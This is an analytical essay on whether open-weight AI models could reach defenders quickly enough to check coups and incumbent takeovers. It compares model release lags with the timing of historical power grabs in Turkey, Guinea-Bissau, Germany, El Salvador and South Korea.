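# Can Open AI Models Catch Up Before a Power Grab Is Complete?

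## The claim that open models can check a power grab

An open-weight model, or "open model" for short, is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Supporters of open models give commercial and scientific reasons for publishing them. They also make the political argument that if everyone has capable AI, no government, army or company can use superior AI to seize lasting control. Whether they are right depends partly on how quickly open models catch up with the best closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. Open models currently trail, and a seizure of power can be complete before the gap closes.

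Guinea-Bissau's 2025 coup illustrates how much faster a power grab can move than open models catch up. On 26 November 2025, a day before the results of a disputed election were due, army officers announced on state television that they had removed the president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló. They closed the borders, imposed a curfew and took over the electoral commission, according to International IDEA's *Guinea-Bissau* (2025). A general, Horta N'Tam, took the oath as transitional president the next day, according to Semafor's *General named new Guinea-Bissau leader after coup* (2025). On 2 December, six days after the officers' announcement, the commission said that it could not publish final results because most of the tally sheets and electronic systems had not survived the coup. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model 93 days behind the best public closed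 models on 3 December 2026. The coup was a conventional one and is relevant to AI only for its pace.

### What releasing the weights means

A language model turns text into numbers, runs a very long calculation on them and turns the result back into text. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that the calculation applies to its input, and training sets them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model in Raschka's comparison, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot and has about 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte each, they would fill about three terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive, but running the model takes far more memory than a home computer has.

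Most people never handle such a file. They use an app, or their software sends requests to a model on the developer's machines, and the developer decides what the service will answer and who may use it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of arrangements, from models that nobody outside the company can use, to apps and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights, to weights released with the training code and data. Most of what people call open-source AI is less open than the last of these. Outsiders can run and alter the model, but they lack the materials to rebuild it from scratch.

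A user who has the model's weights can run it on their own or rented computers and keep sensitive documents away from any third party. They can also study its internals and fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning works as well for removing the developer's safeguards as for teaching the model a minority language or a branch of law.

A developer cannot take back an open model once it is released. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the model's page, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual users, but anyone who has a private copy can post it again. The developer also cannot fix a flaw for every user at once, as a company that hosts a closed model can. It can only publish a new version and wait for people to adopt it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, treats this as a reason for caution about open release of increasingly capable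 models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Supporters of open release do not dispute the lack of control, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories, acknowledges it.

For the political argument, though, it is an advantage that released weights can't be recalled. A newspaper that relies on a hosted model can lose access the day a new regime pressures the provider, but if it has the weights on its own server, it can use the model for as long as it has the server.

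### Why wide access might prevent domination

The argument is that capable AI gives economic, military and political power to whoever controls it, so if only a few people control it, they may become more powerful than everyone else combined. Publishing model weights would give many people the capability, so a group that tried to seize control with AI would face opponents who also have AI, and nobody would hold a decisive advantage. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists the danger this is meant to prevent, exclusive access to coup-enabling AI, among its risk factors.

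Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, gave an early and full version of the case. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, just as nobody can make a pen that is impossible to misuse. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee therefore ends up keeping the full model from the public and allowing only a narrow service built on it. This divides society into insiders who have the full model and outsiders who don't. Insiders can fine-tune the model, study how it works and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead keeps growing. Rich outsiders can train their own model and unscrupulous ones can steal one through bribery or blackmail, but everyone else goes without. Howard thought the insiders could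 become more powerful than any state.

He argued that most people are not malicious, so if everyone had the best models, far more skill would go into finding and countering threats than into creating them. He pointed to computer security, where broad participation has helped to uncover weaknesses, but he added that open source is "not a silver bullet".

The appeal to numbers is the part of the argument that is hardest to apply to power grabs, because participants in a contest for control of a state are not equally powerful. Open weights remove the advantage of exclusive possession of a model, but a group that also commands an army, or has a thousand times as many chips to run copies of the model, keeps those advantages over others with the same weights.

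Brooks's *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) addresses the gap between open and closed models. OpenAI had just released its first open language model in half a decade, two days before its stronger closed model GPT-5, and Meta had delayed its largest open model. Brooks thought companies were converging on a rule that open models may exist so long as they stay behind the frontier, the most capable models of the time. He warned that this would lead to "digital feudalism", in which workers, small firms and public agencies rent essential tools from a handful of companies and cannot inspect or change them. He accepted that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw, but he wanted good evidence of serious risk before anyone restricts them, with outside evaluation before release if necessary.

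Brooks also valued open weights because auditors can look inside a model for concealed faults, such as a tendency to repeat propaganda or plant hidden weaknesses in code. This protects institutions choosing their own tools, but it does much less against a group whose model stays closed.

By July 2026 the emphasis had moved from access to authority. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objected to a "permissioned frontier", where a few private companies decide who may do advanced research and on what terms. His example was an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski complained that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. The episode shows that a provider can weaken a hosted model without its users knowing.

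He wants a research commons, a shared institution with top researchers, public and philanthropic money, and computing power comparable to that of the leading companies. He rejects "openness at all costs" and concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories.

Howard, Brooks and Konwinski all argue for openness at or near the frontier. Howard asks what would happen if the *most powerful* models were open, Brooks attacks the practice of holding open models back, and Konwinski wants a new institution that can work at the leading edge. Their case is strongest when open and closed models are equally capable. Open models currently lag by months, so a further argument is needed to show that a trailing model would restrain anyone.

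The blogger Scott Alexander is more doubtful, and thinks open weights probably will not survive in the long run. His August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, describes them as the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, and perhaps "the difference between being free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". He thinks governments do little about a threat until it strikes and then do a great deal, so he expects a ban after the first serious wave of AI-assisted hacking, or after an AI-assisted anthrax attack that kills even two people. He is neutral on a ban himself, and until one of those attacks happens he would let supporters of open weights try to prove him wrong. If he is right, new open models could stop appearing before any power grab begins. Copies people had already downloaded would still work, but would fall further behind with every closed release.

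Alexander also says that someone with an open model can use it but cannot improve on it as a frontier laboratory could, because progress depends so heavily on computing power. If he is right, full access would help outsiders build better models much less than Howard expected. Alexander puts the gap between closed and open models at about six months and counts it as a protection, because if the closed models turn out to be safe and the open ones dangerous, society has six months' warning in which to prepare. But the same gap would leave people resisting a power grab six months behind, so shortening it would help them while leaving society less time to prepare for dangerous open models.

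### Arriving in time, and reaching someone who can act

A check on power works only if it is available when people need it and they are still in a position to use it. A better tool for detecting electoral fraud would have been of little use to Guinea-Bissau's electoral commission three months after the coup, because soldiers had taken over the commission and most of the tally sheets no longer existed. A year after the coup, according to allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026), a report by Radio France Internationale, the main political leaders were in exile and the authorities had in effect indefinitely postponed the election due on 6 December 2026.

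Howard wrote that a society that lets AI power concentrate may be unable to reverse the process, and that surveillance might make even violent resistance ineffective. He was arguing for spreading the technology early, but these risks are equally a reason to doubt that spreading it late would work.

Supporters of open models can reply that defenders already hold older open models, and that a model a few months behind may be good enough to trace forged documents or protect a network. The letter that Microsoft published calls for defenders to have "comparable" capabilities, which need not mean identical ones. Supporters can also argue that a would-be ruler who expects capable opposition may decide against trying, and that speed does not always favour the side that moves first. Fast contests go to whoever is ready when they start, and in Niger that was the ruling junta. When young soldiers mutinied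 against it in August 2026, Russian forces intervened and the mutiny was over in about 24 hours, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026).

### Kinds of power grab and the terms for their timing

A *power grab* is an illegitimate attempt by a person or small group, such as officers, politicians or company leaders, to gain control that others cannot check. In a *coup*, the military or other state elites illegally and overtly try to remove the sitting leader. In a *self-coup*, the sitting leader moves rapidly and illegitimately against the institutions that limit the leader's power, for instance by shutting down the legislature. An *incumbent takeover* is any expansion of a sitting leader's power past existing limits, whether overnight or over many years, so every successful self-coup is also an incumbent takeover.

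Real events can be hard to classify. Embaló's opponents suspected that he had arranged his own removal to escape an electoral defeat. He has always denied this. If his opponents were right, the events of November 2025 were closer to a self-coup than to a coup.

*Entrenchment* is a position of power that rivals can no longer undo by ordinary means such as elections, courts or competition. It can come well after the seizure of power. N'Tam held the presidency within a day, but it is debatable whether his position was entrenched then, a week later when the vote count proved unrecoverable, or only when the promised election did not take place.

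Six quantities describe the race between a power grab and the spread of AI:

- *Consolidation time* (T) is the time from the first open move of a power grab to entrenchment.
- *Holding time* (H) is how long a developer uses a model internally before releasing it to the public. Outsiders can rarely observe it. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached their published scores earlier with private models.
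- *Release lag* (L) is the time from the first public closed model at some level of capability to the first open model at that level. It stops on the day the weights come out. For Kimi K3.1 Pro it was 64 days, and the 93 days quoted earlier include the month that had passed since.
- *Adoption lag* (A) is the time from a model's availability to its working use inside an institution, such as a court or a newsroom.
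- *Head start* (S) is how long the group seizing power has already had a capability when its first open move comes.
- *Usable catch-up time* (R) is the time from that first open move until defenders have a comparable model in working use. It equals H, L and A added together, less S.

A hypothetical case shows how they fit together. The group is inside an AI company and can use the new model from its first day of internal use.

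| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The company starts using a new model internally |
| 1 March | The company releases it to the public as a closed service |
| 1 April | The group makes its first open move |
| 1 May | The group's position becomes entrenched |
| 1 July | An open model reaches the same level |
| 1 January, a year after the start | Courts and newsrooms have the open model in working use |

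The holding time is two months, the release lag is four months (the average that the research group Epoch AI found for 2026), and the adoption lag is six months. The group attempting the power grab has a head start of three months and needs one month to consolidate, while the defenders' usable catch-up time runs from 1 April to the following January. A longer head start would shorten the catch-up time, because the open model would be closer to release when the group moved, but it would also give the group more time to prepare unseen.

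The defenders could subscribe to the closed service in March instead of waiting for an open model, but their access would then depend on the company the group is part of. The open model they have in use by January matches only what the group had a year earlier, so if the company has kept developing, the group has something better by then. If the group took a slower route to power and needed three years of decrees and court appointments to entrench itself, defenders would have the open model in use for more than two of those years.

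## How fast military coups are decided

Officers who start a coup rarely command the whole army, so they need the rest of it to join them or stand aside. Other commanders often have to choose within hours, knowing little about what their peers will do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh based his theory of coups on that choice in his book *Seizing Power* (2014). He compiled a database of coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and used hundreds of hours of interviews to study seven attempts in Ghana, according to a review on the political science site Good Authority.

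### A game of expectations

Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person has reason to do what the others are doing. An officer who picks the losing side may face prison or execution, and fighting for that side risks soldiers' lives for a lost cause. Officers therefore try to guess which side will win, and join it.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that the game in Singh's book is the "battle of the sexes", named after a story about a couple who prefer different evenings out but would both rather go together than alone. In the version below, two officers each command a unit. Officer A would like the coup to succeed, and officer B would like the government to survive. The payoffs are illustrative, with A's listed first.

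| | B joins the coup | B stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins the coup** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A stays loyal** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If two commanders choose different sides in a coup, their units fight each other, which is the worst result for both. If they choose the same side, neither gains by switching alone. It is therefore stable for both to back the coup or for both to oppose it, and the payoffs alone don't determine which happens.

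What A and B expect of each other can decide the outcome. Suppose B thinks A will join the coup with probability *p*. Joining is worth *p* to B on average, and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − *p*), so B joins if *p* is above two-thirds, even though B prefers the government. A, who favours the coup, joins if A thinks the chance of B joining is above one-third.

Preferences matter even less when the officers have more to lose from a fight. If each officer gets −10 instead of 0 when they choose different sides, A's threshold rises to about 48% and B's falls to about 52%. They still want opposite things, but they would act differently only if they thought the odds were almost even. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took.

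The side that enough officers expect to win will win, so plotters tend to announce that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. Every officer who hears a broadcast knows that the others have heard it too, which game theorists call common knowledge. Private messages could give them the same information, but each officer would still have to wonder what the others knew.

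*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) extends the idea to a large number of potential participants. In the model, the regime has strength θ, and the coup succeeds if the share of people who join is at least θ. If θ is zero or less, the regime falls even if nobody joins, and if θ is above one, it survives even if everyone does. In between, the outcome depends on how many people join. Nobody observes θ exactly, but each person gets a slightly different impression of it and joins if the regime looks weaker than some cut-off. When these impressions are accurate enough, the model has only one equilibrium, unlike the two-officer game. In that equilibrium, regimes below a critical strength fall and those above it survive, so close to that point a small difference in strength decides the outcome.

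### Coups as battles and as elections

Singh tested two explanations of how coups are decided against his database and found both inadequate. One, an older view that Orbach associates with Edward Luttwak's handbook on coups, treats a coup as a battle that the more competent or better-armed side wins. Singh objects that both sides hold back because they want to rule the country without ruining it, and that losers usually surrender or flee. The other treats a coup as a violent election among the powerful, in which the side with more support wins.

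Orbach accepts much of the coordination theory but thinks Singh is too quick to dismiss ideology. In the attempt to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944, the conspirators assured other officers that the whole army was with them. This had some effect while Hitler's fate was unclear, but supporters began to desert them once the radio announced that he was alive. Both sides believed that German soldiers would not follow their generals against a living Hitler. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers began to think the rebels would win, but then the emperor, whom few soldiers would openly defy because they regarded him as divine, ordered the army to put down the revolt.

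I think these cases show where expectations come from more than they refute the theory. An officer in Berlin who only wanted to be on the winning side still had to predict what ordinary soldiers would do, which depended partly on their loyalty to Hitler. Force also shapes expectations, because a claim of victory is hard to believe when the other side plainly has more troops nearby.

The Strategy Bridge gives a more damaging example, a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that Singh cites as evidence for the importance of controlling information. The plotters controlled the message, but the attempt collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested them.

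*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) puts more weight on who takes part. In its model, influence over the outcome comes from arms, command and proximity, and having more people adds nothing. If that is right, giving thousands more civilians a capable AI model would do little in the first hours of a coup unless it changed what people with troops expected or could do. All these theories assume that the forces are made up of people who can hesitate or refuse, which would be less true if AI systems replaced soldiers.

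### What the datasets count as success

Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count a coup as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed by this rule because its leaders removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and some other lists of coups require a month in power. They considered defining success by whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, but that would require knowing the plotters' motives. Because the seven-day threshold was chosen to classify outcomes, it is weak evidence of how long coups take. Powell and Thyne also exclude self-coups, such as South Korea's brief martial law of December 2024.

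The *Coup d'État Project*, from the University of Illinois's Cline Center, has a larger list. Version 2.2.2 covers 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. Excluding the conspiracies, about 54% succeeded. This version was released in February 2026 to correct one entry that the previous version had wrongly marked as a conspiracy. The entry's identifier combines Guinea-Bissau's country code with the date 26 November 2025.

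Coup attempts fell from roughly 12 a year in the 1960s to three at most by 2016, according to On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, a radio programme that drew on Powell and Thyne's research. Baker and colleagues point out that the success rate has changed much less. Capozza's explanation is that plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of being hanged, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept and reveals little about the regimes they attack. By that reasoning, a technology that made coups easier would mainly lead to more attempts, and the share that succeed might hardly change.

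### Turkey's attempted coup, hour by hour

At about 10 p.m. on 15 July 2016, soldiers closed the bridges over the Bosphorus in Istanbul, and military jets flew low over Ankara. Shortly after 11, the prime minister, Binali Yıldırım, told a television channel by phone that part of the army was attempting a coup. A little after midnight, a newscaster on the state broadcaster, TRT, read a statement from the plotters. The statement did not name a leader, and Singh told On the Media that it lacked credibility because a newscaster read it.

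President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had not yet appeared, and there were rumours on Twitter that he was on a plane over Germany, asking for asylum. Within about half an hour of the TRT statement, he spoke to the country by iPhone video call on CNN Türk, a private channel, and urged people to go into the streets. Crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup.

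Soldiers entered CNN Türk's studios and interrupted its broadcasts at around three in the morning, more than two hours after Erdoğan spoke. He landed in Istanbul at about the same time. The soldiers on the main Bosphorus bridge surrendered before seven, roughly nine hours after the first visible moves, although fighting continued in Ankara.

The Strategy Bridge treats Turkey as evidence against Singh, because the plotters took over TRT, CNN Türk and the newspaper *Hürriyet* and still lost. But they reached CNN Türk only after Erdoğan had used it, so they did not control the main channels when it mattered most. Orbach has a better objection. He thinks that no group can monopolise information in a country with so many television, radio and internet channels, and that the crowds in Turkey mattered more than Singh's theory allows.

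The video call and television channel that helped Erdoğan in 2016 were ordinary technology. They were useful because they already worked and the plotters didn't control them that night. Television also gave his call a mass audience. Singh was unsure how much social media could change a coup, because Twitter spreads information quickly but privately, so users can't be sure what everyone else has seen.

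### How long other coups took

A search found no measured distribution of coup durations. Many of the older datasets that Powell and Thyne combined did not give the day or month of each event. The table below therefore gives the durations of several documented cases. The dates for Haiti and Congo-Brazzaville come from the coup appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017), and those for Germany and Japan from Orbach.

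| Coup or mutiny | What the time covers | Approximate time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1944 | First claims of army support to the first desertions | A few hours | Failed |
| Turkey, 2016 | Closing of the bridges to the surrender on one of them | 9 hours | Failed |
| Niger, 2026 | Start to end of the mutiny against the junta | 24 hours | Failed |
| Guinea-Bissau, 2025 | Television announcement to the new president's oath | 1 day | Succeeded |
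| Haiti, 1970 | First shelling of the palace to the rebels' departure by sea | 2 days | Failed |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Removal of Gorbachev to his return | 3 days | Failed |
| Japan, 1936 | First assassinations to the desertion of rebel troops | 4 days | Failed |
| Congo-Brazzaville, 1968 | First removal of the president to his announced resignation | 32 days | Succeeded |

Eight cases, most of them failed coups, can't give a reliable average, but they show that a coup can be over within a day and that fighting can continue after the outcome is decided. In Japan, the emperor's order decided the outcome, but the generals took three days to end the coup because they wanted to avoid a battle in central Tokyo.

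In the slow case, Congo-Brazzaville, the army removed President Massemba-Débat on 3 August 1968 and reinstated him a day later. A leading officer then set up a rival council, fighting broke out at the end of the month, and on 4 September the officer announced that the president had resigned. Powell and Thyne recorded two coups, on 3 and 30 August. The appendix treats the whole sequence as one event, which makes it a month-long coup rather than two short ones.

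A second Haitian case, from April 1989, shows how quickly an attempt can fail without a partner. Four officers kidnapped the ruler, General Prosper Avril, as he came home from a party before dawn, and drove him to the airport to deport him, but his guards rescued him there. The attempt collapsed when the general the rebels wanted as president turned them down. Two days later, the government deported three of the rebels.

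### From control to security

Coups had removed Avril's two predecessors in June and September 1988. It had taken much less time to seize power than to become secure in it.

Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, measured how long leaders last after a coup installs them. Those who survived the first 180 days stayed in power for about 6.6 years on average. Of the 152 leaders in Zhu's main comparison, 75 eventually lost power through another coup, a forced resignation or an assassination. Because the study excludes leaders who lasted less than 180 days, the average overstates how long a new coup leader could expect to last.

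It is less clear that the coup itself makes these leaders insecure. Zhu found that their risk of removal was 77% higher than that of leaders who came to power by regular means, based on conditions when they took office. When the analysis allowed conditions such as economic growth and political violence to change over time, the difference fell to 26% and was no longer statistically significant. The type of regime mattered more. Leaders of military regimes faced about three times the risk of those in dominant-party regimes. But coups often create military regimes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

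New rulers can also replace the constitution. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Coups and Constitutional Change*, found a 42% chance of a new constitution after a successful coup. A new constitution can help entrench the new rulers, but it comes after they have seized power.

Consolidating a successful coup can therefore take far longer than the times in the table. With a release lag of about four months, an open model would arrive too late for every contest in the table unless the plotters had a long head start, but it could still arrive during the years when the new rulers are insecure. The threat to rulers in those years comes largely from other people with soldiers, though. Zhu cites a dataset of political leaders in which coups removed 246 of the 374 who lost power irregularly, so a ruler's insecurity may help rival officers more than it helps courts or newspapers.

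## How sitting leaders take over through decrees and laws

After surviving the coup attempt of July 2016, the Turkish government used it to expand the president's power. Within a day it had suspended more than 2,700 judges. Five days after the attempt, President Erdoğan declared a state of emergency, which lasted two years. In April 2017 voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that abolished the post of prime minister and gave its powers to the president. A president who wants more power already gives the orders, signs the decrees and appoints many of the people who might object, while officers plotting a coup have to persuade other officers to break orders.

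*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) compiled data on more than 1,900 regimes from 1789 to 2016 and found that they most often ended through coups or through transformations guided by the incumbent. The second category also includes leaders who loosened their own rule.

### What the databases count

*Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, with the perpetrators, targets, methods and key date of each. Goldsmith combined his own research with eight earlier datasets, which differed even on where and when self-coups had happened. Another 90 incidents nearly met his criteria, so more than a third of the plausible cases fall outside his definition. He also found that countries receiving more international economic aid after a self-coup tended to be less likely to hold competitive elections, though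 he offers this only as an illustration of how the data can be used.

*Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) is broader in scope. It counts every kind of takeover by a sitting leader, in democracies and dictatorships, from closing a parliament to evading a term limit. Its dataset has 495 takeover events by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. The average of nearly two events per leader suggests that many leaders take power in several steps. For each takeover, it estimates the year it began, how long the leader took to begin it and how long it lasted. Dating by year works for slow takeovers but is too coarse to time one completed overnight.

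John Chin and Joe Wright, who compile a dataset of coups called Colpus, use a narrower definition. They leave out power grabs that follow constitutional procedure, such as Evo Morales's court-approved escape from term limits in Bolivia in 2017. In an Asia Times article in December 2024, they counted 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coup attempts. A third of the self-coup attempts had come in the previous decade.

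The coordination game described earlier offers one reason for the higher success rate. In a self-coup, people obey the leader by default, so those who resist have to coordinate. But leaders also choose when to try, and most presumably wait until they expect to win, so the rate does not show that four in five presidents could carry out a self-coup if they wanted to. The rate also can't be applied to Goldsmith's 147 cases, which are not limited to elected leaders.

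### The usual steps, and the one that protects the rest

*Emergency powers* are the quickest tool, because they often need only a signature. They can allow the government to ban meetings, censor news and detain people without trial. But many constitutions let them lapse or let the legislature end them, so a leader who relies on them alone may not keep them for long. Chin and Wright found emergency declarations in only a quarter of self-coup attempts in democracies. Attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections were much more common.

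A loyal *legislature* can renew an emergency indefinitely, confirm the leader's appointees and, with a large enough majority, rewrite the constitution, as Viktor Orbán's party did in Hungary. A leader facing a hostile legislature can try to shut it down, as Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, did in July 2021. *Courts* can strike down all of these moves, and leaders counter them by dismissing judges, lowering judges' retirement age or adding seats.

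Leaders put pressure on the *media* through prosecutions or cruder methods, as in South Korea, where officials discussed cutting off water and electricity to critical outlets. In the *security services*, they usually promote friends. They can also change *election rules*, including term limits, district boundaries and the membership of the electoral commission, which determine whether voters can still reverse the other changes.

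*Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) found that when democracies declined, checks on the government by other state institutions usually weakened first, followed by those of the media and civil society, and then elections. The paper covers all 69 episodes between 1900 and 2021 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. It compares 31 indicators of these checks, two at a time, to see which tended to fall first.

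This order is only a tendency, and other research finds a different order. Sato and colleagues cite a comparison of eight countries where democracy declined especially severely between 2010 and 2020, in which governments typically targeted the media, universities and civil society before formal institutions.

The order also differed very little between democracies that broke down and those that recovered, with one exception. Episodes typically ended in breakdown if they began with cuts to the legislature's capacity to investigate the government, the independence of the electoral commission, or oversight of the executive by bodies such as prosecutors and auditors. This does not prove that losing those checks caused the breakdown, since a leader strong enough to disable them early may have been likely to win anyway. But they plausibly matter, because investigators and electoral officials produce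 the evidence that courts, newspapers and voters need to object to whatever comes next.

Capturing the body that can legally cancel the leader's decisions probably does more than any other step to protect the rest of the takeover. Once the constitutional court is friendly to the leader, its rulings make further decrees and terms in office lawful, and opponents have nowhere to challenge them. In some countries the legislature, rather than a court, has the power to cancel the leader's decisions. Either body depends on soldiers and police to accept its rulings, so a leader who has filled the security services with loyalists may be able to ignore it.

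### Why age protects democracies from coups but not from their leaders

People often say a democracy has "consolidated" once it has lasted long enough to be safe. Svolik (2014) made this idea testable in *Which Democracies Will Last?*. Nobody can observe consolidation directly, so he inferred it from what statisticians call a *change point*, in this case a time in a democracy's life when the risk of breakdown shows a large and lasting drop.

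In the simplest version, let *h*(*t*) be the chance that a democracy which has survived to age *t* breaks down in that year:

*h*(*t*) = *p*₁ if *t* < τ, and *h*(*t*) = *p*₂ if *t* ≥ τ, with *p*₂ well below *p*₁

The method estimates the change point τ, and the risks before and after it, from the ages at which real democracies broke down. If no value of τ fits the record clearly better than a constant risk does, there is no evidence of consolidation.

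Suppose, hypothetically, that the yearly risk is 5% until age 20 and 1% afterwards. Of 100 new democracies, about 36 would reach age 20 and 29 would reach 40. If the risk stayed at 5%, only 13 would reach 40. With enough countries, a gap that large is easy to detect, even though nobody saw any particular democracy become safe.

Svolik analysed democratic breakdowns through military coups separately from those through incumbent takeovers, because combining them could hide a change in one of them. He found that new democracies consolidate against coups, but he found no point at which they consolidate against takeovers. The two risks also had different causes. A country can therefore permanently end the threat of a coup without reducing the risk of a takeover by its president.

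Chin and Wright are more optimistic that age protects a democracy. They think self-coups typically don't happen in long-established democracies, which have built up civic habits and organisations over generations. The two views are partly compatible, because Svolik was looking for a marked drop in risk and might have missed a slow decline over many decades. But South Korea had been a democracy for 37 years when its president sent soldiers into the legislature, so a few decades of democracy don't rule out an attempt.

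### Three takeovers at different speeds

The cases below lasted from a few hours to more than four years. These durations depend a good deal on the choice of start and end dates.

| Country | First open move | Loss of the main legal check | Last step counted | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 30 January 1933: Hitler becomes chancellor | 23 March 1933, after 52 days | 2 August 1934: Hitler takes over the presidency | 18 months |
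| El Salvador | 1 May 2021: legislature dismisses the constitutional judges | The same day | 31 July 2025: legislature ends presidential term limits | 4 years and 3 months |
| South Korea | 3 December 2024: Yoon declares martial law | Never | 4 December 2024: Yoon backs down | 6 hours |

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933. The appointment was legal, and the cabinet contained only two other Nazis. On 28 February, the day after a fire in the parliament building, Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press and allowed the national government to take over the states. Police arrested thousands of Communists. Even so, the Nazis won only 44% of the vote in the 5 March election and needed a coalition partner for a majority.

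The Enabling Act gave the cabinet power to make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. It needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and it passed on 23 March by 444 to 94, with Nazi paramilitaries in and around the building. The Communist deputies were in prison, in hiding or abroad, and only the Social Democrats voted against. The bill would have passed even if all 201 Communists and Social Democrats had been there to vote no, because the 444 votes in favour would still have been about 69% of the total. But with all of them voting, it would have failed without the Catholic Centre Party, whose leaders had accepted Hitler's assurances about the church and the constitution.

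By 14 July 1933 the Nazis were the only legal party, so elections could no longer remove them. But President Hindenburg could still dismiss Hitler as chancellor, and the army was loyal to Hindenburg. On 30 June 1934 Hitler began a purge of the Nazi paramilitary leaders, whom the generals saw as rivals. When Hindenburg died on 2 August, Hitler combined the offices of president and chancellor, and soldiers swore an oath to him personally. Parliament had stopped being a check on Hitler 52 days after his appointment and 23 days after the emergency decree, but the presidency, the last office that could lawfully dismiss him, stayed out of his hands for a year and a half.

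**El Salvador.** Nayib Bukele tried force first. In February 2020 he walked into the legislature with armed soldiers to demand approval of a security loan. The legislators refused, and the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court ordered him not to use the army that way. A year later his party won 56 of the 84 seats, exactly the two-thirds it needed to dismiss judges.

El Salvador's new legislature, controlled by President Bukele's party, met on 1 May 2021. That evening it dismissed the attorney general, who could investigate Bukele, and all five members of the Constitutional Chamber, which could overrule him. The judges ruled that their removal was unconstitutional, but within hours police had escorted their replacements into the building.

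The later steps met little legal resistance. In September 2021 the new judges ruled that a president could serve two terms in a row, although earlier judges had read the constitution as forbidding it. After gangs killed dozens of people in one weekend in March 2022, the legislature declared a state of emergency and renewed it month after month. In 2023 the legislature cut its seats from 84 to 60. Bukele won a second term by a landslide in February 2024. On 31 July 2025 the legislature approved and ratified an amendment that abolished presidential term limits and lengthened the term from five years to six.

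Bukele still defends indefinite re-election, according to *Nayib Bukele busca tercer mandato y defiende reelección indefinida* (Panamá América, 2026). He registered as a candidate in November 2026 and could stay in office until 2033, according to *Bukele busca quedarse en el poder hasta 2033* (Diario Co Latino, 2026). *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition* (Colón and Ramazzini, 2026) reported in August that only two opposition candidates had come forward for the February 2027 election and their parties together had less than 3% of the expected vote.

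It is hard to say when Bukele became entrenched, because he is very popular and might well win a fair election. The courts lost the ability to remove him in May 2021, but whether voters have lost it too will only become clear if they turn against him. The uneven pace of the takeover matters most for the timing question. The process took 51 months, long enough for several generations of new technology to reach the country's institutions, but the court that could have made the most use of them lost its independence on the first evening.

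### Why South Korea's assembly could act in time

Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea's conservative president, faced an opposition majority when he declared martial law on television at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the media under military control, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. Soon after 1 a.m. the assembly voted to demand an end to martial law, and at about 4:30 a.m. Yoon said he would comply, as *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration* recounts.

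The assembly could demand an end to martial law at once, without waiting for a court or an investigation. Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all members, or 151 of 300, demands it. All 190 members who reached the chamber voted in favour. By Chin and Wright's count, 18 of them were from Yoon's own party, so the other 172 would have been enough.

Getting 151 members into the room was harder. According to the German research institute GIGA (2025), the soldiers arrived late, which gave members a chance to enter. Opposition leader Lee Jae-myung livestreamed himself rushing to the building and asked the public to come and defend it. Crowds blocked the troops from the main hall, while members climbed walls or pushed through the cordon. Soldiers easily took control of the electoral commission's offices, where nobody had organised a crowd.

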